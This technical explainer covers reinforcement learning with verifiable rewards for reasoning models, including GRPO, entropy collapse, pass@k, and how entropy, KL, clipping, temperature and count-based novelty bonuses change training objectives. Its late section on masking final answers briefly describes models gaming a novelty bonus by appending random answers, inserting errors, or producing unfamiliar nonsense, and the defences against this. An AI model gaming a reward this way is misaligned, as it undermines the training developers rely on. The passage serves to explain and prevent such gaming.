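# Transient exploration bonuses and persistent diversity objectives in reasoning-model training

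## How reasoning models are trained by reward, and why their answers grow alike

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Its developers first train a base model to predict text, then improve it by reinforcement learning. In each training step, the model attempts questions, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and an update makes the better-rated ones more likely. Accuracy rises, but repeated attempts at the same question tend to become more alike. Developers have responded by modifying this step to reward variety as well as correctness. A transient exploration bonus is a reward for variety that fades or disappears before training ends. A persistent diversity objective stays in place to the end and favours a final model that produces varied attempts.

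### One training step

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the model's output by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running code against tests. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works for broad qualities such as helpfulness but works poorly for multi-step inference. In RLVR, the model usually receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, only at the end, with no separate reward for the intermediate steps.

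The model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over answers to a given prompt. Suppose an integral can be solved by either substitution or integration by parts. A policy might solve it correctly by substitution with probability 0.3, solve it correctly by parts with probability 0.1, and give a wrong answer with probability 0.6. Substitution and integration by parts are different modes, or kinds of solution, while two wordings of the substitution argument belong to the same mode.

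For each prompt in a batch, the policy generates a group of complete answers, called rollouts, often eight or sixteen of them. The program marks each one. Each rollout then receives an advantage, which measures how much better it scored than a baseline. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the baseline is the group's own mean. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, give the formula as

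$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \varepsilon}$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $\bar{R}$ the group mean, $\sigma_R$ the group's standard deviation and $\varepsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. If two of eight rollouts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward gives no direction for that prompt.

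The update changes the model's parameters to make rollouts with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one batch can move any probability. Many developers also subtract a KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. If the reference splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. At a weight of 0.001, used in one of the experiments below, the penalty subtracts less than 0.0004 from a reward of 1. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the penalty resists growing confidence in an answer whether the answer is right or wrong.

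### Entropy and pass@k

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For probabilities $p_i$ it equals $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Two answers with probability 0.5 each give an entropy of 0.69, two with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33, and one certain answer gives zero. Entropy collapse happens when the policy's entropy falls towards zero during training. Researchers often compute entropy over the next token (a word or word-piece), but this can mislead because, as Lochab and colleagues note, a model can remain uncertain about individual tokens while its finished solutions all take the same approach.

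Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single question with success probability $p$, it is $1-(1-p)^k$. Evaluators estimate it from $n$ recorded rollouts, $c$ of them correct, as $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. When k is large, pass@k is sensitive to rare successes. A question that the policy solves once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 0.01 and a pass@256 of 0.92. If its success rate falls to one in ten thousand, pass@256 drops to 0.025, while pass@1 falls by less than a percentage point.

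### Why the commoner correct answer gains on the rarer one

A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model solves an integral by substitution or by integration by parts. Lochab and colleagues prove that any policy that gives only correct answers maximises the RLVR objective, whether it spreads its probability evenly over them or gives the same one each time. Any tendency towards similar answers must therefore come from how training reaches that maximum.

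A simplified model shows the pull. Let the policy choose from a finite list of answers to one prompt, with an adjustable number $z_i$, the logit, for each answer, and set probabilities by the softmax rule $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The expected reward is the success rate $V = \sum_j p_j r_j$, where $r_j$ is 1 or 0. Training by gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on $V$. A small rise in $z_i$ raises $p_i$ at rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_j$ at rate $p_i p_j$. Adding up the consequences for $V$ gives

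$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i r_i - p_i\sum_j p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - V).$$

The bracket is the advantage before division by the standard deviation. The factor $p_i$ accounts for sampling, since an answer that comes up three times as often is pushed three times as much. For the integral, $V$ is 0.4, and the rates are as follows.

| Answer | Probability at start | Logit's rate of change at start | Probability when V = 0.70 | Probability when V = 0.99 |
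|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by substitution | 0.30 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Correct, by parts | 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.6 × (−0.4) = −0.24 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The logarithm of the ratio between the two correct answers' probabilities is the difference of their logits, so it grows at rate $(p_A - p_B)(1 - V)$, here 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The more common answer therefore gains on the other even though both earn the same reward. The last two columns show how the probabilities evolve under these equations if the 0.6 belongs to a single wrong answer. Integration by parts first becomes more likely, because probability shifts from the wrong answer to both correct ones. Once the wrong answer has little probability left, substitution grows at the expense of parts. Parts ends up less likely than it was at the start, and the ratio rises from 3 to about 24.

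Penalizing wrong answers does not correct the imbalance. Wang and colleagues show that when an update makes a wrong answer less likely, it raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most.

The analysis so far describes the expected update in a simplified model. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which rescales every rate for a prompt by the same factor and so changes the speed of the update but not its direction. Sampling only a few rollouts matters more. Two correct answers with equal probability stay equal in the expected update, but in a real group one will appear more often by chance, and the next update starts from that imbalance. Lochab and colleagues ran GRPO on a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, where they could observe the whole distribution. Although the outputs started with equal probability,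 the policy collapsed onto an arbitrary one. Rare answers are also likely to be missed in sampling. An answer with probability 0.001 has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a group of eight, and when it does not appear, it receives no reward while competing answers become more likely.

### When the base model overtakes the trained one

The best-known evidence that this narrowing has a downside comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models caught up and passed them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model of 32 billion parameters led by about 9% at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training set rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while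 pass@256 fell. Because lucky guesses are more likely to count at large k, the researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on one set of 25 hard questions and found at least one valid chain for 24 of them.

Yue and colleagues also tested two simple explanations for the loss. Adding a KL penalty with weight 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's helped slightly but did not close the gap, so low entropy explains at most part of the loss. They concluded that RLVR makes a model faster at finding solutions the base model could already reach, but adds no new ones.

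The two-answer derivation cannot by itself produce this crossover, because success on the prompt only rises in the table, and pass@k rises with it at every k. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves more generally that if each prompt had its own separate policy and training followed the full expected gradient, no prompt's success rate would ever fall. A crossover in expectation therefore needs strategies that several prompts share. Suppose a policy uses each of two strategies half the time, at random, and the first solves three problems out of four while the second solves only the fourth. Pass@1 is 0.50 and pass@8 is 0.996. Training on reward increases the first strategy's share. When that share reaches 0.9, pass@1 has risen to 0.70, but success on the fourth problem has dropped from 0.5 to 0.1 and pass@8 has fallen to 0.89. Liu shows that if every strategy is the only way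 to solve some prompts, any update that raises average pass@1 must lower success on some prompt. How far real models meet that assumption is an empirical question.

Later measurements make the crossover look real but less general than the 2025 plots suggested. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, observed that estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same rollouts, so separate error bars cannot establish that two curves cross. With a test that treats the curve as a whole, only one of nine public trained models showed a crossover at token limits of 3,000 to 16,000, and that result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of these null results are weak evidence, since one of the tests had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a loss in Yang's simulations. The limit on answer length also mattered a great deal, because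 a truncated answer usually counts as wrong. At 8,000 tokens, one base model reached the limit in 30.6% of its answers, against 12.2% for its trained counterpart.

Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, tested at 32,000 tokens on 1,060 competition problems held out of the training data, fell behind their base somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no loss that the evidence supported. In separate controlled runs from one small base model, all four GRPO variants fell behind the base at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

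Results for individual problems fit poorly with a general decline on hard questions, since the trained model improved on most of them. The late loss came from 2% to 3% of the hard problems, where the trained model had settled on a single wrong answer, often the base model's most frequent mistake. Yang found two competition problems that the base model solved equally often, 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never.

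Researchers also disagree about what a falling pass@256 means. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that if a question yields one correct rollout in eight, and its true success rate is near 1/8, its pass@256 is already practically 1. More training on that question can narrow the policy but cannot raise the score. In their run, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number of losses on other questions hid these gains in the average. A lower pass@256 therefore does not necessarily mean that training taught the model nothing new. The policy still narrowed, mostly after pass@1 had stopped improving.

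### Why developers reward variety

Some narrowing is useful because a user who asks once wants the answer most likely to be right, and on easy questions a policy loses little by settling on one reliable method. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues against raising entropy everywhere, because easy prompts benefit from concentration, while training needs to preserve the spread of answers on prompts at the edge of a model's ability.

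Developers may add an incentive for variety to help the model find better solutions during training. An update can reinforce only what the policy samples, so a method that no longer appears in the samples can't be reinforced, and lost variety on solved questions may spread to questions the model has yet to solve. Developers with this aim treat variety as a means of search and can let it decline once the search is over.

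Others want the finished model to give varied answers. Someone who can easily check many candidates, such as by running code, benefits when the candidates differ. Lochab and colleagues also argue that variety makes a model more robust, because if some correct answers are later ruled out, a policy spread evenly over all of them keeps the most probability on those that remain in the worst case. A developer with this aim needs the variety to still be present when training ends.

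## The two incentives defined, and the cases that are hard to classify

Researchers often write both incentives with the same formula, the task reward plus a weighted bonus:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] + \lambda\,B(\pi)$$

The first term is the policy's expected reward. $B(\pi)$ measures how varied or unfamiliar the policy's answers are, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much $B$ counts. When $B$ is entropy, this is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) traces the uses of this objective from robot control to language models.

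The formula describes the objective at one moment in training, so telling the two incentives apart requires knowing how $\lambda$ changes over time. Suppose two developers both train with $\lambda = 0.1$, and one of them sets it to zero halfway through. Their objectives are identical up to that point. Afterwards, one is training for correct answers alone, and the other for answers that are both correct and varied.

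### The test

The classification depends on whether the term is still in the objective when training stops, and whether it changes which policy would score highest on the objective, even if training never finds that policy.

A transient exploration bonus disappears by the end of training, leaving only the task reward, which gives no credit for variety among correct answers. A persistent diversity objective remains at the end of training and gives a varied policy a higher score than a repetitive one. Some techniques fit neither definition. For example, a flat bonus of 0.1 for every answer could stay in the objective permanently without changing how it ranks policies.

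The test depends on what the final objective favours, not on what the developer wanted. If a developer adds an entropy bonus to help the search and never removes it, the final objective still favours variety. Another developer may want a varied finished model but set the bonus to zero in the last stage, so that nothing in the objective favours variety.

Names are also an unreliable way to tell the two incentives apart. Taricco observes that the same entropy term can serve as an aid to exploration, a diversity objective or a tie-breaker between equally good behaviours. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) groups sampling temperature, entropy bonuses and rewards for novelty under exploration. This grouping suits a survey of how models search, but it doesn't show which of these devices change the policy that training aims for.

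### Two correct answers and one wrong one

This example uses the integral from the previous section, with two correct answers (substitution and parts) and one wrong one. The bonus is the entropy of the policy over these three answers. The table gives the scores of four policies with and without a bonus of weight 0.1.

| Substitution / parts / wrong | Expected reward | Entropy | Score with λ = 0.1 | Score with λ = 0 |
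|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 90 / 10 / 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.033 | 1 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.069 | 1 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0.777 | 0.67 |

To find the best policy exactly, maximise $\sum_i p_i r_i - \lambda\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\lambda}}.$$

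With $\lambda = 0.1$, each correct answer has weight $e^{10}$, about 22,026, and the wrong answer has weight 1. The best policy therefore splits its answers about 50/50 between the two methods and gives the wrong answer 0.002% of the time. With $\lambda = 0$, every split between the correct answers is equally good.

The best policy remains an even split between the correct answers as the bonus is lowered. At $\lambda = 0.001$ the split is still 50/50, and the wrong answer has almost no probability. Other splits become equally good only when $\lambda$ is exactly zero. Taricco writes that a small weight recovers ordinary reward maximisation. This is true of the expected reward, but any positive weight favours an even split between correct answers, and ordinary reward maximisation does not. It also follows that removing a bonus need not undo an even split, though it removes the force that would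 restore the split after a chance imbalance.

A bonus weight of 0.1 seems to do almost no harm in this example because there is only one wrong answer. If there were 44,000 wrong answers, each with weight 1, their combined weight would match that of the two correct answers, and the best policy would be wrong half the time. This helps explain why developers find entropy bonuses hard to tune.

### Three ways for a bonus to disappear

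A developer can set a schedule in advance for reducing the bonus. *Entropy Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which trained simulated robots, multiplied the weight of an entropy bonus by a constant slightly below one after every update. With a constant of 0.99, a weight of 0.1 falls to about 0.000004 after 1,000 updates. Exponential decay never reaches zero, so the bonus can still break ties, but by then it is far too weak to matter in a run of ordinary length. A schedule that ends by setting the weight to zero removes the bonus entirely.

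Other bonuses shrink without a schedule. A count-based bonus might be proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times an answer has appeared in training. The bonus for an answer seen 100 times is a tenth of what it was at first. The bonus shrinks only if the things being counted recur. Final answers to a mathematics problem recur often enough for it to fade, but whole solutions almost never recur word for word, so a program that counted those would keep giving nearly the full bonus until training stopped.

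A controller can also switch a bonus on and off according to the policy's measured entropy. The developers of Skywork-OR1, a family of open reasoning models, describe such a controller in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025). At each step $k$ they measured the entropy $e_k$ and set the weight of the bonus, $\alpha_k$, by the rule

$$\alpha_k = \begin{cases} c_k & \text{if } e_k \le 0.2\\ 0 & \text{if } e_k > 0.2\end{cases}$$

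The stored value $c_k$ starts at zero, rises by 0.005 after each step on which entropy is below the target of 0.2, and falls by 0.005 after each step on which it is above. Ten steps below the target would bring the weight to 0.05. On any step where entropy is above 0.2, the bonus is off and the model trains on the task reward alone. The bonus returns whenever entropy falls below 0.2 again.

### Applying the test to the hard cases

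| Device | Present when training stops? | Changes which policy is best? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small entropy bonus, never removed | Yes | Yes, favours an even split between correct answers | Persistent |
| Adaptive weight that enforces an entropy floor | Yes, as a rule | Yes, excludes policies below the floor | Persistent |
| KL penalty to a fixed reference, never removed | Yes | Yes, favours the reference's own proportions | Persistent, for variety the reference already has |
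| KL penalty cut to zero | No | No | Transient |
| Pass@k reward with fixed k | Yes | Only where no single strategy solves every problem | Persistent on such problems |
| Pass@k reward with k shrinking to 1 | No | No | Transient |
| Clip-Higher | Yes | No | Neither |
| High temperature in training only | Yes, in sampling | No | Neither |

#### Small entropy bonuses

A fixed bonus weight of 0.001 is common. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), for example, uses it as a baseline. If the weight stays in place until training ends, the bonus counts as persistent under the test, and in theory its optimal policy is split as evenly as that of a bonus a hundred times larger.

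Even so, its effect on a real run can be slight. In the simplified gradient model of the previous section, suppose the policy splits its correct answers 90/10. The reward pulls it further towards the more common answer, with a strength of about 0.8 times the failure rate. An entropy bonus of 0.001 pulls the other way with a strength of about 0.0004, so the reward's pull is stronger until the policy fails less than about once in 2,000 attempts. With a bonus of 0.1, the two pulls are equal at a failure rate of 6% or 7%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation further weakens the bonus relative to the reward, because it magnifies the reward's pull when failures are rare.

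A bonus's effect also depends on what it measures. Most entropy bonuses reward token entropy, averaged over the answer. In a 1,000-token answer, an even choice between two methods at a single token adds 0.69 nats to the total but only 0.0007 to the average. The model can increase its bonus far more by varying its wording throughout. Even a persistent bonus of this kind may therefore do very little to encourage different methods.

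#### Adaptive entropy weights

Skywork's bonus has a weight of zero on any step where entropy is above the target. If training stopped on such a step, a reader who looked only at the final weight would call the bonus transient. The test has to apply to the rule that sets the weight, because that rule was still in force and would have turned the bonus on if entropy had fallen below the target.

The rule amounts to maximising the reward under the constraint that entropy stays at 0.2 or more. Applied to the whole answers in the integral example, a floor of 0.2 would permit any split between the correct answers up to about 95/5, and all of these would be equally good. This is a weaker requirement than a fixed bonus, under which a 50/50 split always scores best. *ARES* (2025) sets out the mathematics for a similar constraint, a limit on KL divergence. At the optimum, the weight on that constraint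 is positive only if the policy's KL divergence equals the limit.

Controllers of this kind predate language models. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) describes a 2018 controller that learns the weight on the entropy bonus by gradient descent, raising it when entropy is below a target and lowering it when entropy is above.

A more selective version comes from Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*. They set the target at 40% of the policy's entropy at the start of training and adjust a global weight $\alpha_t$ to hold it there. (Skywork's printed rule would let $c_k$ go negative during a long spell of high entropy, although the report defines the weight as non-negative. Zhang and colleagues write the limit at zero into their rule.) They then share the bonus out by difficulty. If $g$ is the fraction of correct rollouts for a question, its weight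 is

$$\lambda_t = \alpha_t\,\frac{\max(0,\;0.2-g)}{0.2}$$

A question with no correct rollouts gets the full weight, one with a single correct rollout in eight gets 37.5% of it, and one with two or more in eight gets nothing. The integral, which the policy solves 40% of the time, would receive no bonus. The bonus is therefore transient for each question, because it vanishes once the policy can solve that question reasonably often, but it is persistent across the training set as long as some questions remain hard.

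Their experiments give some support to this division. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a fixed bonus weight, a larger weight raised accuracy on a hard dataset and lowered it on an easy one, and a weight of 0.1 caused a sudden drop on both. With the adaptive method, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 55.4% pass@1 and 76.0% pass@32 on four mathematics benchmarks, against 46.0% and 66.0% with plain GRPO. But Clip-Cov reached 55.0% and 75.2% without any entropy bonus. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes Clip-Cov as holding back updates to a small subset of tokens whose probabilities and advantages rise and fall together. High pass@k after training is thus poor evidence that the objective contained a reward for variety.

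#### KL penalties

A KL penalty with weight $\beta$ also has a best policy that one can write down:

$$p_i = \frac{p_i^{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\text{ref}}\,e^{r_j/\beta}}$$

If the reference model gives substitution 30%, parts 10% and the wrong answer 60%, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy gives them 75%, 25% and 0.007%. It keeps the three-to-one ratio between the correct answers instead of evening it out. A KL penalty kept until the end of training is therefore a persistent objective, but it only preserves variety the reference model already had. If the reference always used substitution, so would the best policy.

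Developers can also reduce this penalty to zero during training. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trained models to write database queries, used a weight of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, so the penalty counts as transient under the test. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with this schedule and to 0.10 without the penalty. Accuracy was about 2% better with the schedule.

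The effect of a given weight depends heavily on the run. A weight of 0.001 barely changed pass@1 for Yue and colleagues, but in the second stage of one Skywork experiment it pulled the policy almost all the way back to the reference and kept accuracy on a competition benchmark from improving much.

Some KL penalties measure distance from a reference policy that changes during training. KL-Cov, one of the baselines in *HEALing Entropy Collapse*, penalises divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, but only at selected tokens. Once the policy stops changing, both the divergence and the penalty are zero. The penalty slows change without favouring any particular policy, so it is neither a transient exploration bonus nor a persistent diversity objective.

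#### Pass@k as the reward

A developer can also use pass@k itself as the reward. This objective has no bonus, so we can't classify it by what happens to $\lambda$, but the test still works.

On a single problem that the policy can learn to solve every time, the change makes no difference to the best policy. Always using substitution gives a pass@k of 1, and so does alternating. Things are different when the policy cannot tell which strategy a problem needs. Take again the policy with two strategies, one of which solves three problems out of four while the other solves only the fourth. If $s$ is the share of attempts that use the first strategy, the average pass@k is

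$$\frac{3\left[1-(1-s)^k\right] + \left[1-s^k\right]}{4}$$

and for k above 1 it is highest where $(1-s)/s = 3^{-1/(k-1)}$.

| k in the reward | Best share for the strategy that solves three problems | Pass@1 of that policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 75% | 0.63 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.55 |
| 8 | 54% | 0.52 |

A pass@8 reward kept until training ends favours a policy that uses both strategies about equally, which considerably lowers the success rate for anyone who asks only once. If k shrinks to 1 before training ends, the best policy goes back to using one strategy every time, so the incentive is transient. If the model learns to recognise the fourth problem, it can match strategy to problem and solve all four on the first attempt. Even a fixed k then gives it no reason to vary its strategy on a given problem.

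#### Clip-Higher

When training makes a token more likely, the clipping rule usually stops rewarding the increase once the token's probability has grown by 20% in one update. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, points out that this limit restricts unlikely tokens more than likely ones. A token with probability 0.9 can rise to 0.999, since a 20% increase would take it past 1, while a token with probability 0.01 can only reach 0.012. DAPO's Clip-Higher method raises the upper limit, typically to 28%, and leaves the lower one unchanged. If every update reached the limit, a token starting at 0.01 would need 22 updates to reach 0.5 under the usual rule and 16 under Clip-Higher.

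Clip-Higher loosens a limit on the size of each policy update and does not reward the policy for being varied. When every rollout is correct and all advantages are zero, there is no update to limit. Changing the limit does not change which policies have the highest expected reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training runs, likewise describes Clip-Higher as loosening a constraint rather than adding a bonus.

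Clipping can affect where training ends up. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that clipping shifts entropy even when the rewards are random, so the effect doesn't depend on the policy learning anything. When many policies are equally good, this steady drift in entropy may determine which one a run reaches.

The effect is not dependable, however. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Clip-Higher raised pass@32 from 66.0% to 74.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model but made no difference for the 4-billion-parameter one (64.0% and 63.9%). Entropy kept declining slowly in the run they plotted. In the run described in *What Broke & Why*, Clip-Higher seemed at first to have prevented entropy collapse but had only delayed it.

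Related methods multiply or otherwise adjust a token's advantage according to its entropy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one that treats entropy as a constant when computing the update, so training does not directly optimize for higher entropy. This method also changes the size of the steps but keeps the task reward as the goal.

#### Temperature during training

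Sampling temperature divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and a temperature below 1 sharpens it. Raising it during training makes rarer answers appear more often in the sampled group without changing any answer's reward. Temperature is therefore a search method and adds neither kind of incentive.

Lowering the sampling temperature after training makes the model's choices less varied, even though its parameters stay the same. If a model trained at temperature 1 splits 75/25 between two methods at the token where it chooses one, it will split about 83/17 at temperature 0.7.

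Developers use "annealing" for different ways of changing temperature. *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lowers the temperature linearly over training. Exploratory Annealed Decoding, described in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), lowers it within each answer, so that the opening tokens are the most random, and resets it for the next answer. This annealing therefore never removes the randomness, however long training lasts. The method in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) sets a temperature for each prompt, higher where the policy has been failing and lower where it has been succeeding. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that the policy never mastered, the average temperature stayed above 1 until training ended.

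### What the developers of released models used

Most published recipes don't use an entropy bonus. Zhang and colleagues note that recent RLVR pipelines often omit it because the right weight is hard to find. The two most detailed accounts from developers of released models show this difficulty from both sides.

*Magistral* (2025), the report on the French company Mistral's first reasoning models, describes a test of an entropy bonus on a 3-billion-parameter model. With training on mathematics alone, entropy fell despite the bonus. With training on mathematics and code, entropy exploded at the same bonus weight. Mistral dropped the bonus and relied on Clip-Higher, adjusting the upper limit between 0.26 and 0.28 during training to keep entropy stable. For the smaller released model, Magistral Small, it set the limit at 0.3 because that model had already learned from the larger one's solutions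 and started with much lower entropy. Mistral also removed the KL penalty, reasoning that the policy moved far from the reference anyway and that storing the reference used computing power.

By the test, Magistral's training contained neither incentive. Clip-Higher's upper limit never returned to the usual 0.2, but it was never a reward for variety. Mistral credits Clip-Higher with both better exploration of rare reasoning steps and more diverse outputs, so its stated purposes cover both sides of the distinction. Mistral sampled at temperature 1.0 when training Magistral Small and evaluated its models at 0.7, so the published scores come from a sharper distribution than the one it trained. It also found that a line in the system prompt, "Be as casual and as long as you want", raised entropy and helped exploration. An instruction like that can remain in use after training, but it isn't part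 of the objective.

Skywork's developers kept the entropy bonus and automated it with a controller, which they report using to keep entropy up throughout training. In the run that produced Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, entropy generally stayed at or above 0.2 through every stage. They sampled at temperature 1.0 and used no KL penalty in any stage of the released models. For two of the three models, they also made only one update per batch of rollouts, because they had found that repeated updates on the same batch made entropy collapse faster.

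Skywork-OR1's developers say their purpose is exploration and the capacity to go on learning. They mention that low entropy reduces the diversity of outputs, but mainly as an obstacle to further training. Their device therefore counts as persistent under the test, even though they wanted it for search and someone who knew only that purpose would have expected them to remove it.

Other developers adjusted sampling or clipping. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares training temperatures of 0.6, 0.85 and 1.0 and recommends choosing one that keeps temperature-adjusted entropy around 0.3. At 0.6, entropy began near 0.15 and the policy explored too little. At 1.0, early rewards were 3% to 4% lower than at 0.85. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a recipe for unusually long training, adopts Clip-Higher and DAPO's practice of discarding prompts that the policy always solves or always fails. The stated purpose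 is to maintain "exploration and output diversity", but the paper doesn't indicate which of the two would matter after training.

The disclosures omit details that matter for the classification. Mistral gives the range of its clipping limit but not the steps at which it changed. It describes how data difficulty, length limits and batch sizes differed between Magistral Medium's training stages, but doesn't mention the sampling temperature. These recipes also date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about how developers trained the leading models of 2026.

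## Rewarding answers new to training against rewarding answers that differ within a batch

A developer who rewards unusual answers has to decide what to compare them with. Historical exploration compares an answer with all the answers the model has given to the same question since training began, while batch exploration compares it only with the other rollouts sampled for that question at the same time. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) drew this distinction for language models in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* and trained models with each kind of incentive.

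Older work on reinforcement learning has a similar split. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) contrasts global bonuses, which are based on how new a situation is relative to everything an agent has met in its lifetime, with episodic bonuses, which reset each episode.

### How narrowing spreads to unsolved questions

Song and colleagues began with ordinary GRPO and treated all the answers sampled during a training run as one series. With 16 rollouts per question in each pass through the data, for example, ten passes produce 160 answers to each question. They compared the answers from training with the same number from the base model before GRPO, counting how many questions had at least one correct answer and how many different answers each set contained.

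GRPO solved its training questions faster than the base model at first, but the base model eventually overtook it. The policy being trained also produced fewer distinct answers than the base model, including on questions the policy had never solved.

The loss on unsolved questions is surprising because the reward doesn't favor any answer when every rollout is wrong. If the model learned each question separately, it would keep guessing at an unsolved question as the base model does. Song and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to learning on the solved questions. As the model concentrates on one answer to each solved question, it also concentrates on fewer answers to the unsolved ones. This effect, which they call the transfer of diversity degradation, slows the search on the questions where the model most needs new guesses.

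Some of the gap could arise because the questions still unsolved in training need not be the ones the base model failed to solve. Chen and colleagues found a related loss among questions the base model had never solved. The trained model could solve some of them by the second pass through the data but no longer could by the twentieth.

### Counting answers over the whole of training

Count-based bonuses come from the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) sets out, picks the machine with the highest value of

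$$\hat{R}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log t}{n_t(a)}}$$

where $\hat{R}_t(a)$ is the machine's average payout so far, $t$ the current round and $n_t(a)$ the number of times the gambler has played it. The second term favours machines with few plays, whose payouts are still uncertain.

Because whole solutions almost never recur, Song and colleagues counted final answers, treating mathematically equivalent ones as the same. Even with a large number of samples, the base models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. The historical bonus for answer $a$ to question $x$ is

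$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times the model has given that answer in training. The bonus is 1 for an answer seen once, 0.5 for one seen four times and 0.1 for one seen 100 times. Unlike the UCB rule, this formula has no $\log t$ in it, so an answer that the model stops giving never regains its bonus.

The training program multiplies the bonus by 0.1 for Llama models or 0.2 for Qwen models, then adds the result to the rollout's advantage. If two of eight rollouts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73, so adding 0.2 makes little difference. If all eight are wrong, only the bonus and a weak KL penalty move the policy. The bonus therefore matters most on unsolved questions.

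#### Masking the final answer

A model could easily earn this bonus by reasoning as usual and then writing a random number at the end. To prevent this, Song and colleagues mask the final answer when they compute the bonus's effect on the policy. A rollout's probability is the probability of its reasoning multiplied by the probability of its answer given that reasoning, and the bonus can change only the first factor. The bonus makes reasoning that leads to a rare answer more likely, but doesn't encourage adding a rare answer to familiar reasoning. The mask offers less protection if the model learns to insert errors into its reasoning, since those errors also produce rare answers.

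Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, guard against gaming differently, by giving a novelty bonus only to correct rollouts. When they gave it to all rollouts, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward by generating unfamiliar nonsense. Counting final answers would be of little use under their rule, since correct rollouts on a mathematics question normally share one answer. They measure novelty from the model's internal activations instead.

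#### Baselines

The UCB rule assumes that payouts are random, so trying the same machine again gives more information about it, but a mathematics checker always grades the same answer the same way. Once the checker has marked 12 wrong, generating it again adds no information, yet the plain historical bonus still rewards it slightly. Song and colleagues suspect that this repeated encouragement of wrong answers harms performance on new questions.

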